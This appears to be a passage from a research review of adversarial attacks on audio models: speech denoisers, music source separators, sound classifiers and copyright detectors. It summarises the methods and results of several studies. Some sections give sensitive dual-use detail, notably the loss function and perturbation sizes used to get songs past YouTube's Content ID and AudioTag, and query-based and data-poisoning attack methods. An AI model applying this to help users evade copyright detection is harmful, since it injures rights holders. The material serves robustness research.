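*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports white-box attacks on four denoisers. One is the speech version of Demucs, and the other three, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet, apply complex masks to a spectrogram.

The attack minimised short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a score that compares how the energy of two recordings rises and falls in each frequency band. A score of 1 means the patterns match. The researchers had also tried squared error, which the attacks on music separators used, but it often only made the denoiser leave the background noise in. Other instruments leak into attacked vocal stems in a similar way, which suggests that the choice of loss explains part of that leakage.

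To hide the perturbation, Schwarzer and colleagues computed a masking threshold much as Qin and colleagues did, added temporal masking, and lowered the whole threshold by 12 dB. After every step, they turned down any part of the perturbation that exceeded the lowered threshold. Each attack ran for about an hour, or between 5,000 and 20,000 steps depending on the denoiser.

The tests covered 20 utterances for every combination of denoiser, background noise and reverberation. Without an attack, the denoisers raised the STOI of a noisy recording by about 0.04. Under attack, MP-SENet lowered it by 1.25, Demucs by 1.08, FRCRN by 0.99 and Full-SubNet+ by 0.49. The attacks worked even on almost clean speech, which has very little background noise to hide them. Full-SubNet+ did better because its gradients grew so large that the attack calculation became unstable, but this is weak protection because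 an attacker may find a way around it.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then listened to five-second clips from the other three denoisers, with the threshold lowered by 16 dB instead of 12. They could transcribe almost none of the words in the attacked outputs, although the speech was intelligible before denoising. By the study's 95 percent bounds, their word accuracy was at least 46 percentage points higher for the attacked recordings before denoising, and also for the denoisers' normal output.

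In the ABX test, the same listeners were right 59 percent of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard a difference in about 18 percent of the pairs. The analysis, which allowed for differences between listeners and between clips, could not rule out pure guessing. A simpler test that treated all 180 answers as independent would probably have found the score significantly better than chance. The noise was hard to hear, but the experiment doesn't show that nobody could hear it.

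### Limits of the speech attack

Each perturbation worked only on the denoiser it was computed for. When the researchers ran it through the other three denoisers, the output scored 0.03 to 0.08 above the input, so those denoisers were still improving the speech. Perturbations didn't carry over between three trained versions of Demucs either. The researchers then made the task easier by computing each perturbation on two versions together and undoing the 12 dB reduction. This made the third version's output somewhat worse, but not unintelligible.

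An attacker also needs to know what the speaker will say. Schwarzer and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, which are single noise signals that work on many utterances. They kept the background noise and the room the same across utterances, which should have helped, but the perturbations did only slight damage while they remained hidden. An attacker targeting a live conversation would therefore have to know the words in advance or find a way to delay the sound. A recorded song is an easier target in this respect because the attacker has the whole file before anyone separates it.

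A simulated over-the-air attack added a room's echoes to the speech, the background noise and the perturbation. It also loosened the audibility limit by 6 dB, which made slight crackling audible. Every denoiser except Full-SubNet+ still failed badly. With echoes recorded in real rooms, STOI fell by more than 0.4 when the background noise was no more than 30 dB below the speech. The test did not play the sound through a loudspeaker, so it left out distortion, automatic volume control and audio compression, any of which could weaken the attack.

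White noise was a partial defence. Adding it to the attacked recording at an SNR of 15 dB masked much of the perturbation, but noise loud enough to help also made the denoisers worse at denoising. The researchers didn't test an attacker who planned for the added noise.

### Putting a chosen sentence in the output

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried to make the denoisers output a different sentence, by raising the output's STOI against the target sentence and lowering it against the real one. This didn't work when the target was in another person's voice or a cloned voice. It seemed to work with real recordings of the same speaker, where the output scored above 0.5 against the target, but listeners heard at most "a faint robotic hint" of the target sentence. A high STOI therefore didn't mean that anyone could understand the output, even though a low one had reliably indicated unintelligible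 speech.

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, had more success. They built three enhancers around the same type of network, so that the main difference was how each produced its output:

- The direct-mapping enhancer returns the spectrogram of the clean speech.
- The masking enhancer multiplies the noisy spectrogram by a complex mask whose real and imaginary parts lie between −2 and 2.
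- The diffusion enhancer starts from the noisy recording plus random noise and removes the noise in 25 steps, adding a little fresh random noise along the way.

The researchers drew 100 random pairs from a test set, each with a noisy recording of one utterance and a clean recording of another. Over 150 steps, the attack minimised the squared difference between the enhancer's output and the clean recording. It limited the perturbation's L2 norm and how far each part of the perturbation could rise above the masking threshold.

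Five versions of the speech recogniser Whisper then transcribed the outputs. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the attacker's sentence. A perfect match scores 0, and extra words can raise the rate above 1. In the table, the SNR compares the noisy recording with the perturbation. All rows except the first use the same L2 limit.

| Allowed excess over the masking threshold | Direct mapping | Mask | Diffusion |
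|---|---|---|---|
| no limits at all | 0.02 (SNR −2.9 dB) | not given | 0.47 (SNR −11.0 dB) |
| 20 dB | 0.20 (SNR 12.9 dB) | 0.23 (SNR 12.9 dB) | 0.80 (SNR 7.9 dB) |
| 10 dB | 0.49 (SNR 12.1 dB) | not given | 1.15 (SNR 10.3 dB) |
| 0 dB | 1.37 (SNR 7.9 dB) | 1.34 (SNR 8.5 dB) | not given |

With an allowance of 20 dB, the output of the direct-mapping and masking enhancers mostly matched the speech the attacker wanted. The diffusion enhancer's output mostly didn't, although its perturbation was louder, at 40 percent of the recording's amplitude versus 23 percent for the other two. The small gap between the direct-mapping and masking enhancers' rates, 0.20 and 0.23, means little by itself because the rates varied enormously between clips. The masking enhancer's output also scored slightly worse on two measures of speech quality, so it may be a little harder to control.

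The attack by Schwarzer and colleagues never used Whisper, so Whisper's transcripts are a fairer check on it than STOI. Trinh and colleagues instead aimed their attack at the recogniser itself, and controlled the transcript rather than the sound. Their noise made the recogniser transcribe two separated voices alike, although the voices still sounded clearly different and separation quality had dropped by only 0.34 dB.

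Part of the diffusion enhancer's resistance comes from its random noise, which changes from run to run. Makarov and colleagues fixed the noise so that the attacker could plan for it, and repeated the attack with no limit on the perturbation's loudness. The word error rate fell from 0.47 to 0.27, with a somewhat quieter perturbation. With random noise, the rate was 0.22 for 15 diffusion steps and 0.57 for 35. But 150 attack steps may be too few when the noise keeps changing, so a longer attack might do better than these figures suggest.

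### Why one attack gained control and the other didn't

The most likely reason is that the attacks could use different amounts of noise. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the noise at least 12 dB below the masking threshold, while the noise in Makarov and colleagues' most successful attacks could exceed it by 20 dB or more. The difference is nominally 32 dB, or a factor of 40 in amplitude, though the two groups calculated the threshold differently.

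Makarov and colleagues didn't run a listening test, but a perturbation with 23 percent of the recording's amplitude is probably easy to hear. The attacked recordings for the direct-mapping enhancer scored 3.2 against the originals on POLQA, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality. Recordings with the quietest perturbations in the study, at an SNR of 32 dB, scored 4.6, but those perturbations no longer controlled the output, and the word error rate was 1.17.

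The last row of the table shows the same thing. The attacker lost control of both enhancers once the perturbation had to stay at the masking threshold, which confined it to places where the recording would hide it. Apparently the attack needed other places too. Total loudness wasn't the obstacle, since these perturbations had more energy than those in the 20 dB row.

The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Well-hidden noise can make speech unintelligible, but making an enhancer output a chosen sentence has so far required noise that is probably audible. This may only reflect the weakness of current attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues ran thousands of steps but used a score that turned out to be a poor guide to the target, while Makarov and colleagues used a better loss but ran only 150 steps. Neither study combined the better loss with thousands of steps under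 a strict noise limit.

An attacker can also try to control the output by tampering with the training data. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) trained speech enhancers on poisoned examples so that the enhancers would output a fixed phrase when given clean speech. Whisper transcribed the phrase exactly for 84 percent of outputs from one enhancer and 46 percent from another.

### What a mask can and can't create

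Because a mask only multiplies the mixture's spectrogram, it can't put sound into an empty cell.

Suppose a flute holds the A at 880 Hz, with nearly all its energy in the fundamental, and an attacker wants the separated stem to contain a trumpet playing the A an octave below. The trumpet needs harmonics at 440, 880, 1,320, 1,760 Hz and so on, but the flute supplies only the one at 880. The attacker would have to supply the rest through the perturbation, in effect adding a very quiet trumpet to the recording. If the perturbation is 40 dB below the flute, a mask with weights between 0 and 1 can't make those added harmonics any louder. The mask used by Makarov and colleagues can multiply a cell by at most 2√2, or 9 dB, which would still leave them at least 31 dB below the flute, with under 3 percent of its amplitude.

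Some complex masks have no such built-in limit and could in principle amplify the perturbation much more. But training on ordinary songs does little to encourage extreme amplification, so an attacker would have to make the network behave in a way unlike anything in its training.

A dense mixture gives the attacker more sound to shape. In a chorus with distorted guitars and cymbals, most spectrogram cells already contain energy, so a mask could produce something like a trumpet by turning down everything else. The speech results support this, because the masking enhancer was nearly as easy to control as the direct-mapping one, and its input was speech in background noise, which also fills much of the spectrogram. A mask should therefore give the most protection for sparse recordings, such as a solo flute, and the least for loud, crowded ones.

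Demucs generates a waveform directly, so its design doesn't impose this limit. When Takahashi and colleagues attacked it, they saw only leakage and suppression, but they didn't try to make it output a particular sound.

### Separators that generate sound

Generative separators learn what vocals or instruments usually sound like and produce a new recording that fits the mixture. *SAM Audio*, for example, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into the requested sound. Such a network could in principle output a trumpet that isn't in the song, because it doesn't have to build its output from the song's own energy.

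Generative systems already add sounds by accident. According to *ArtiFree* (2025), ordinary speech enhancers mainly distort or suppress existing speech, while diffusion enhancers can insert wrong speech sounds, breathing or hissing. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (2026) found little of this at moderate noise levels, but when the noise was more than about 7 dB louder than the speech, the generative enhancers' output contained sounds absent from the clean recording. The separator in *High-Quality Visually-Guided Sound Separation from Diverse Categories* (2023) forces its output to be silent wherever the mixture is silent, partly to prevent invented content.

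These additions seem most likely when the mixture contains little clear evidence of the wanted source. If music separators behave the same way, an attacker would have the best chance with a part that the rest of the band nearly drowns out, where a small change to the mixture might change the network's output. But even if a network adds sounds that aren't in the mixture, an attacker can't necessarily choose which ones. The diffusion enhancer was the hardest of the three to control.

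That result bears fairly directly on music. In *Towards Reliable Objective Evaluation Metrics for Generative Singing Voice Separation Models*, Bereuter, Stahl and colleagues (2025) retrained a diffusion enhancer from the same family on songs and their vocals instead of noisy and clean speech. Thirty listeners from the audio field rated its vocals about as highly as those of a large masking separator. Nobody appears to have attacked this system, but it probably shares some of the speech version's resistance.

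Newer generative separators may have less of that protection. *Diff-VS* (Hung, Vogl and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion separator that scores 10.88 dB on vocals, compared with 12.72 dB for a version of BS-RoFormer trained on more songs. The diffusion separator works best with seven steps, and Makarov and colleagues found that fewer steps made their enhancer easier to steer. Its sampling method, like the one in *SAM Audio*, also appears to use random noise only at the start. If an attacker knew or could fix that noise, the system would be completely predictable to them.

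*Discrete Token Modeling for Multi-Stem Music Source Separation with Language Models* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separator that writes each stem as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from fixed lists of 1,024 codes. A decoder then turns the tokens into sound. The separator always picks the most probable token, so randomness doesn't protect it. However, picking a token isn't a smooth calculation, so the attacks described above can't follow gradients through the whole system. An attacker could instead treat each pick as a classification and try to raise the probability of the wanted token. But each second of a stem takes 400 picks, and early mistakes could lead to wrong picks later.

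## Attacks without access to the model

Someone who wants to fool a commercial stem splitter or a streaming service's instrument tagger usually can't see its parameters, so there are no gradients to follow. Researchers have tried three ways around this:

- **Transfer.** The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute, meaning a model that they can inspect, and then uses it on the target. This requires no contact with the target, but it fails when the two models are too different.
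- **Queries.** The attacker sends altered recordings to the target and uses each answer to decide what to change next. This requires a service that will answer hundreds or thousands of times, preferably with a score and not just a label.
- **A universal perturbation.** The attacker computes one piece of noise that works on many recordings, so they don't need to know the recording in advance. They still need a model to compute it on, so against an unknown target this approach also depends on transfer.

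### Transfer between sound classifiers

Perturbations transferred poorly between music separators and hardly at all between speech denoisers. For instrument recognition, the closest evidence comes from *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019), which attacked five networks from entries to a public competition. The networks give each recording one of 41 labels, which include cello, flute, gong and snare drum as well as buses and fireworks. Each network labels between 80 and 90 percent of test clips correctly.

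White-box attacks on the networks succeeded for more than 99 percent of clips, mostly with perturbations about 50 dB below the recording. When the researchers ran each network's altered clips through the other four, the attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time for any pair of networks.

In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2020) got much higher transfer rates with the same five networks, using VGG13, a plain convolutional network, as the substitute. The table compares how often perturbations computed on VGG13 fooled the other four networks in the two studies.

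| Target | Input | Fooled in 2019 (SNR about 52 dB) | Fooled in 2020 (SNR about 29 dB) | Same wrong label as VGG13 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | same mel spectrogram as VGG13 | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| GCNN | same mel spectrogram as VGG13 | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet | mel spectrogram with different settings | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet | waveform | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The perturbations in the 2020 study had about 14 times the amplitude of those in the 2019 study. They also went further past the boundary between labels, because the attack could continue until VGG13 gave the wrong label a probability of 0.95. The 2019 attacks mostly stopped at much lower probabilities. Either change could explain the higher transfer rates, and the studies don't separate their effects.

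The errors of the two DenseNets may not be due to transfer. In the group's other experiments, random noise at an SNR of 20 dB changed between 13 and 21 percent of labels, and noise at 40 dB changed about 2 percent. Random noise at 29 dB could therefore cause errors at roughly the rates in the table. The wrong labels are also consistent with this explanation. There are 40 possible wrong labels, so an error unrelated to the attacker's target would match it about once in 40 times. For the DenseNet with the mel spectrogram, that would be 0.2 percent of clips, the same as the figure in the table. GCNN, by contrast, gave the attacker's chosen label in about 70 percent of the cases where it was fooled.

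Subramanian and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the input. The DenseNet with the mel spectrogram uses the same number of bands as VGG13 but takes a new frame four times as often. It also has a different architecture and comes from a different team, so the experiment can't show that the input alone blocked the transfer. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) gives some evidence that the input matters, since it found that attacks transferred less between networks trained on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients than between networks trained on ordinary or wavelet spectrograms.

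An attacker who can query the target may be able to build a better substitute through distillation, which means training the substitute on the target's output probabilities. When Subramanian and colleagues trained VGG13 on the outputs of the DenseNet with the mel spectrogram, the overall transfer rate to the DenseNet rose only from 8.9 to 12.2 percent, but the rate for flute clips rose from 34 to 57 percent. Instruments were generally among the easiest labels to attack, with transfer rates of 80 percent for electric piano on GCNN and 70 percent for double bass on CRNN. The per-label figures are rough because the test set averages about 30 clips per label.

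In the 2019 study, Subramanian and colleagues also tried to make classifiers mistake one instrument for another with white-box attacks. With one of the two attack methods, the perturbation needed to get a cello labeled as a violin was only 1 dB quieter than the one needed to get it labeled as a snare drum. With the other method it was slightly louder, although the violin might seem the easier target.

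### Getting a song past YouTube

The best-known black-box attack on a working music service targets copyright detection. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes attacks on YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploads against a library of protected recordings, and AudioTag, a free website that identifies songs. Neither system's method is public.

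The researchers based their substitute on the published method behind the song-recognition app Shazam. That method computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the cells stronger than all their neighbours. Pairs of nearby peaks form short codes called hashes, and a recording matches a song if they share enough hashes. Noise rarely moves the strongest peaks, so the method works even in a loud bar.

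Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt this as a small network with no trained parameters. Its first layer smooths the waveform, which discourages perturbations that rely on abrupt details, since these might not affect another model. The next layer computes the spectrogram, and a final step finds its peaks.

Against the substitute itself, the obvious attack reduces the number of peaks that the altered and original recordings share. It removed 99 percent of the hashes with a change that the researchers describe as unnoticeable. But an attacker can achieve this by moving each peak to the next cell, and another detector would probably still match the song. To make the attack transfer, the researchers used a loss that forces peaks to move further:

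J = Σ over original peaks of max(0, c − (M_wide − M_narrow))

M_narrow is the altered spectrogram's largest value in a small area around an original peak, and M_wide is its largest value in a wider area around the same peak. A peak stops adding to the loss once M_wide exceeds M_narrow by the margin c. The strongest cell in the wider area then lies outside the small one, so even a detector that tolerates small shifts should miss the original peak.

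Saadatpanah and colleagues tested the attack on 30-second excerpts from ten years of top Billboard songs, with samples scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing samples by at most 0.03 got 90 percent of the songs past AudioTag, and the change was hard to notice. Evading YouTube required changes of up to 0.10, and YouTube still caught a third of the songs. They call these larger changes "quite noticeable", although the songs were still recognisable.

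Random noise needed about three times the overall amplitude of the perturbation computed from the substitute's gradients to evade either service, a difference of about 9 dB. Not knowing the target had a larger effect, since the perturbation for YouTube was about 21 dB louder than the one that removed 99 percent of the substitute's own hashes.

A copyright detector is also easier to attack than an instrument classifier in one respect, because the attacker only has to weaken the evidence for a match. Most uploads match nothing in the library, so developers have to set the detector to report a match only when the evidence is strong. To fool a classifier with a fixed list of instruments, the attacker has to make it choose a different label.

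Duan and colleagues improved the attack by combining a similar substitute with some queries to YouTube. They added instrument tracks to sample clips at different levels, uploaded the clips to YouTube and noted which ones it flagged. They then set the substitute's matching threshold for each of eight genres so that it flagged the same clips.

The comparison below rates their attack, which adds extra instruments, and two other attacks by qDev, their prediction of how different a song will sound from the original on a scale from 0 to 5. All the clips had already succeeded against the substitute model.

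| Attack | qDev when 20% of clips evade YouTube | qDev when 80% evade YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruments | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| Noise shaped by a masking threshold | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack | 2.70 | nearly 4 |

The measure is biased towards the extra instruments because Duan and colleagues chose them to minimise qDev. Even so, getting most clips past YouTube required a change that the model predicts listeners would notice.

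These results describe YouTube between 2019 and 2022, and its detector may have changed since. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) reports that research has moved from Shazam's peaks to trained networks that give a recording and its distorted copies similar fingerprints. A substitute built on peaks would probably be less similar to a detector that uses such a network. An attacker could instead use a trained network as the substitute, and Saadatpanah and colleagues expected trained networks to be easier to attack than hand-designed methods.

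### Searching with the target's answers

An attacker without a good substitute model can estimate the target's gradients from its outputs. The simplest way is to change one audio sample slightly and see how the score changes. But a ten-second clip can have 320,000 samples, and a single step of the attack would take a query for each, so practical attacks have to search a much smaller set of possible changes.

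The black-box version of *MAIA* does this by replacing short stretches of a song with newly generated music:

1. It divides the song into chunks of, for example, half a second, and silences each chunk in turn. The more this raises the target's loss per second of silence, the more important the chunk. It then splits the most important chunk into smaller pieces and tests those in the same way.
2. It removes the most important segment and fills the gap with an inpainting model, a network that generates plausible music to fit what comes before and after. A short list of numbers determines which of many possible fillings the model produces.
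3. It tries several such lists, sends the resulting songs to the target and keeps the lists that do the most damage. It then draws new lists near the successful ones and repeats the process.
4. If the target still gives the right answer, it moves on to the next segment.

With at most 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 80.1 percent of recordings against a model that identifies cover songs and on 77.9 percent against a genre classifier. The white-box version succeeded on about 93 percent against both. NES and ZOO, two standard attacks that estimate gradients from queries, succeeded on 66 to 75 percent.

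One hundred listeners rated how hard the changes were to detect, with 5 meaning no perceivable difference. The black-box version scored 3.6 for cover songs and 3.3 for genre, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 for NES and ZOO, so listeners could often hear the changes. The success rate for genre warrants the same caution as the white-box figures because the classifier was still 60 percent accurate after the attack.

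*MAIA* did not test instrument recognition. The method might be less suitable there, because a newly generated stretch of a violin solo could stop sounding like a violin, and the classifier's changed answer would then be correct. This is less of a problem for genre classification, since replacing half a second of notes rarely changes a song's genre.

The attack also depends on what the service returns. To rank the segments, the attacker needs a score that changes gradually. If the service returns only "violin" or "flute", the attacker can't tell whether they are getting closer. A stem splitter returns whole tracks, which contain much more information than a score, but each query requires uploading and processing a song. Limiting the number of queries can be enough to stop an attack. *AudioMarkBench* (2024) tested attacks that erase hidden watermarks from audio and found that existing black-box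 methods worked when the attacker could query the detector many times but failed when queries were limited.

### One perturbation for many recordings

In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues computed universal perturbations for five networks that sort city sounds, such as sirens, drilling and street music, into ten classes. All five work directly on the waveform.

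Their program starts from silence and adjusts one perturbation v to minimise

total loss = loudness of v in decibels + c · G

Here c is a weight, and G measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong labels. The program sums the gradients over a batch of 100 clips before updating v, so the result can't depend on the details of one recording.

After training on 1,000 clips, the program produced perturbations that fooled the networks on 83 to 92 percent of 874 new clips. Perturbations aimed at one chosen label succeeded on 85 to 97 percent. With only one training clip, the average success rate against one of the networks was still 70 percent.

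The noise is much louder than in attacks computed for one recording. The average SNR for the untargeted perturbations ranged from 19 to 30 dB, meaning the noise had between 11 and 3 percent of the recording's amplitude. Abdoli and colleagues report, without giving figures, that people in listening tests could hear the noise but still recognised the original sounds.

These results come from white-box attacks, since the program used each network's gradients. When the researchers tried the untargeted perturbations on the other networks, the success rate fell to between 10 and 70 percent. The quietest perturbation, at 30 dB, transferred worst, succeeding at most 19 percent of the time. The three loudest, at about 19 to 21 dB, succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. Louder perturbations also transferred better in the experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, though here too any noise that loud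 might cause some of the effect.

Speech recognisers seem to be vulnerable to quieter universal noise. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) describe their perturbation as "quasi-imperceptible" and report that it also substantially affected a second recogniser. Separators may be harder to attack this way, since hidden universal noise did only slight damage to speech denoisers.

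### MP3, resampling and loudspeakers

A perturbation also has to work after any processing the recording goes through before it reaches the model. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, applied several common kinds of processing to the altered clips from their first study. The table shows the results averaged over the five networks and four attacks. The last column shows how often the same processing changed the label of an unaltered clip.

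| Processing | Attacker's label remains | Correct label returns | Another wrong label | Unaltered clips relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kilobits per second | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits per second | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 48 kilobits per second | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Resampling to 20,000 Hz and back | 47.9% | 44.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Resampling to 8,000 Hz and back | 27.9% | 41.7% | 30.3% | 44.6% |
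| White noise at 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulated concert hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Most of the attacks still worked after MP3 compression at ordinary quality, as did the perturbations that help a separator. Carlini and Wagner's speech attacks had to be much louder to survive MP3 compression, perhaps because they had to preserve a whole sentence rather than one wrong label.

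Resampling to 20,000 Hz removes everything above 10,000 Hz. This restored the correct label for 98 percent of the clips with the DenseNet that works on the waveform, so the perturbations computed for that network evidently relied on high frequencies. MP3 compression at 48 kilobits per second restored the label almost as often for the same network. An average over several networks can therefore be misleading about any one of them.

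The researchers simulated the concert hall on a computer by applying a recorded echo pattern, without using a loudspeaker or microphone. Real playback also adds distortion and background noise. Abdoli and colleagues report that their universal perturbations performed poorly when played through the air, but they give no figures. Carlini and Wagner's speech examples also failed when re-recorded.

These perturbations were all computed without accounting for the later processing. An attacker who expects MP3 compression or playback in a room can include it in the calculation, as Qin and colleagues did for speech in simulated rooms, but the perturbation usually has to be louder. Playback isn't an obstacle for most music services, because attackers of upload sites, such as Saadatpanah and colleagues, can send the altered file directly.

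## Failures under equalisation, tuning and inharmonic sound

Most of the attacks described so far add something to a recording that no microphone or room would produce. Recordings also change in ordinary ways. A cheap microphone weakens the bass, an engineer brightens the mix, an orchestra tunes to 442 Hz, and an old tape runs slightly fast. The same instruments are still playing, but many of these changes would violate a limit on SNR.

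An experimenter can apply such changes at random and measure the model's average accuracy, which shows how it will do in everyday use if the changes are realistic. Another test is to search for the most harmful change to each recording. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose one mild filter in 20 makes a classifier mislabel any given recording. Applying one random filter to each recording will fool the classifier 5 percent of the time, but someone who tries 30 filters on each recording will fool it on about 79 percent of them (1 − 0.95³⁰), assuming the filters act independently.

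### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. As Sturm explains in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, people bowed slightly when they asked Hans a question and straightened up when he reached the right number. Hans had learned to start and stop tapping when he saw those movements. He failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer.

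*A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) applied the story to music software. A "horse" is a system that appears to perform a remarkable human feat but works "by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)", a phrase quoted in *On horses in MIR* (Sturm, 2014). A confound is a property that happens to correlate with the right answer in a particular dataset. If every flute recording came from one studio and every violin recording from another, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising the studios. Such a classifier would be good enough for someone who only used recordings from those two studios, so Sturm didn't mean "horse" as an insult.

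An ordinary test can't identify a "horse", a system that gets the right answers by relying on a confounded cue, because the test recordings usually share the confound. The experimenter has to change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same.

*Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012) tests how equalisation affects two genre classifiers. The classifiers labelled 78 and 82 percent of clips correctly in a test with ten genres. Sturm passed a country song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys through 90 band filters, switching each band on or off. By changing the settings, he got one classifier to assign the song each of the ten genres in turn, and the other to assign it eight. Sturm describes many of the equalisation changes as minor and points out that people recognise a genre on both AM and FM radio. However, switching a band off completely is harsher than most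 tone controls.

Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, used gentler filters on an easier question, whether a recording contains singing. They split the sound into 96 bands, chose some at random and turned those down by at most 20 dB. Their "deflation" procedure lowers a system's score:

1. Find the recordings that the system labels correctly.
2. Generate a random filter and apply it to all of them.
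3. Keep the filtered version of each recording that the system now gets wrong, and restore the others.
4. Repeat with a new filter until the system does no better than guessing.

"Inflation" does the reverse. It filters the recordings that the system gets wrong until the score is nearly perfect.

Gouyon and colleagues tested three kinds of singing recognition system on three music collections. Filters chosen to inflate the scores raised average F1 to between 0.89 and 1.0, while filters chosen to deflate them brought systems of all three kinds down to the level of guessing. The researchers had not retrained the systems, and the filters did not add or remove a singer. They conclude that the usual test score isn't valid evidence that a system can recognise singing.

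They call the filtered recordings "perceptually indistinguishable", meaning only that a listener would still give them the same label. This is a looser standard than sounding identical, and a 20 dB cut is often audible. Deflation also tries many filters on each recording, so even a fairly robust system could score badly. The speed of the collapse is more informative than the final score. Scores changed clearly within very few rounds, so harmful filters can't have been rare.

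Deflation alone doesn't identify the cue behind a good score. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) also looked for the cues used by a group of genre classifiers. Thirty rounds of deflation raised the error rate from 22 to 78 percent for a classifier that used a mel spectrogram, but only from 16 to 36 percent for one whose input also described in detail how the energy in each band fluctuates. The researchers then replaced the classifier with a simple decision tree to see which parts of the input mattered. Some of the useful information lay below 20 Hz, which is too low for people to hear, and accuracy fell when the researchers weakened those frequencies. The classifier that got better at naming instruments when it received ultrasound also used frequencies people can't hear.

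The clearest case of a horse concerns rhythm. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) examined a neural network that had correctly labelled 190 of 206 dance recordings as one of seven styles, including cha cha, tango and waltz. Shifting the pitch by up to 16 percent, or between two and three semitones, made little difference, but changing the speed by at most about 6 percent, without changing the pitch, reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Speeding up the 12 cha cha recordings by an average of only 3.7 beats per minute made the network mislabel them, mostly as tango.

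Sturm also gave the network series of noise bursts with no rhythmic pattern, and it confidently assigned them to dance styles according to how fast the bursts came. The network was evidently using tempo, which nearly determines the style in this dataset. Competitions do prescribe a tempo range for each style, but a cha cha played slightly faster is still a cha cha. The network hadn't learned the styles' rhythms, although its score seemed to show that it had.

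### Songs between the keys

A recording can also be slightly out of tune with the standard A of 440 Hz, because of old instruments, a cold room or the players' taste. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) tested whether this affects a genre classifier. Their classifier was a network that takes a 96-band mel spectrogram as input. They used two collections of 30-second clips, GTZAN, with 1,000 clips in ten genres, and FMA-small, with 8,000 clips in eight. With a commercial program, they shifted the test clips up and down by as much as five semitones, in steps of about a sixth to a quarter of a semitone, without changing their speed.

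Accuracy was highest without a pitch shift, at 88.0 percent on GTZAN and 61.9 percent on FMA-small. It generally fell as the shift grew, but recovered near each whole semitone and dipped halfway between. Qin and Lerch put this variation at up to about 10 percent.

The likely reason is that most of the training songs use the same grid of pitches. After a shift of one semitone, an A at 440 Hz lands on B flat at 466 Hz, a pitch that occurs in many other songs. After half a semitone it lands on 453 Hz, which few songs use. The pattern was strong for pop, while accuracy on jazz hardly changed with pitch. Qin and Lerch suggest that synthesisers normally default to an A of exactly 440 Hz, whereas musicians tune acoustic instruments themselves, so the training clips for acoustic genres cover more tunings. They also checked the pitch-shifting program's code to make sure it didn't work better at whole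 semitones.

Unlike Sturm's experiments, this one involved no search. Every clip in a test received the same shift, so the dips show how average accuracy could fall in ordinary use, such as on a collection of recordings of historical instruments. Choosing the most harmful shift for each song would lower accuracy further. The smallest shift tested was about 17 hundredths of a semitone, twice the difference between 440 and 442 Hz, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary orchestral tuning.

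When Qin and Lerch trained the network on clips shifted by the same small steps, the dips disappeared, and large shifts also did less harm. Training on shifted music is common, but developers usually shift by whole semitones, which keeps every song on the grid and may not fix the weakness.

Qin and Lerch left instrument recognition for later work. An instrument classifier could also depend on tuning, since tuning to exactly 440 Hz is a clue that a sound came from a synthesiser. Retuning a synthesiser doesn't turn it into another instrument, so a classifier that relied on this clue would be a "horse", a system that gets right answers from cues irrelevant to its task.

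### Filters computed from gradients

Gouyon and colleagues found harmful filters by trying random ones. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) computes them from a classifier's gradients. The filter multiplies every cell in band i of the mel spectrogram by a gain hᵢ, which stays constant throughout the recording, much as a microphone's response would. Each gain must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and a gain of 1 leaves the band unchanged.

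The attack is a modified form of PGD. At each step, the program updates every gain by the rule

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ ) )

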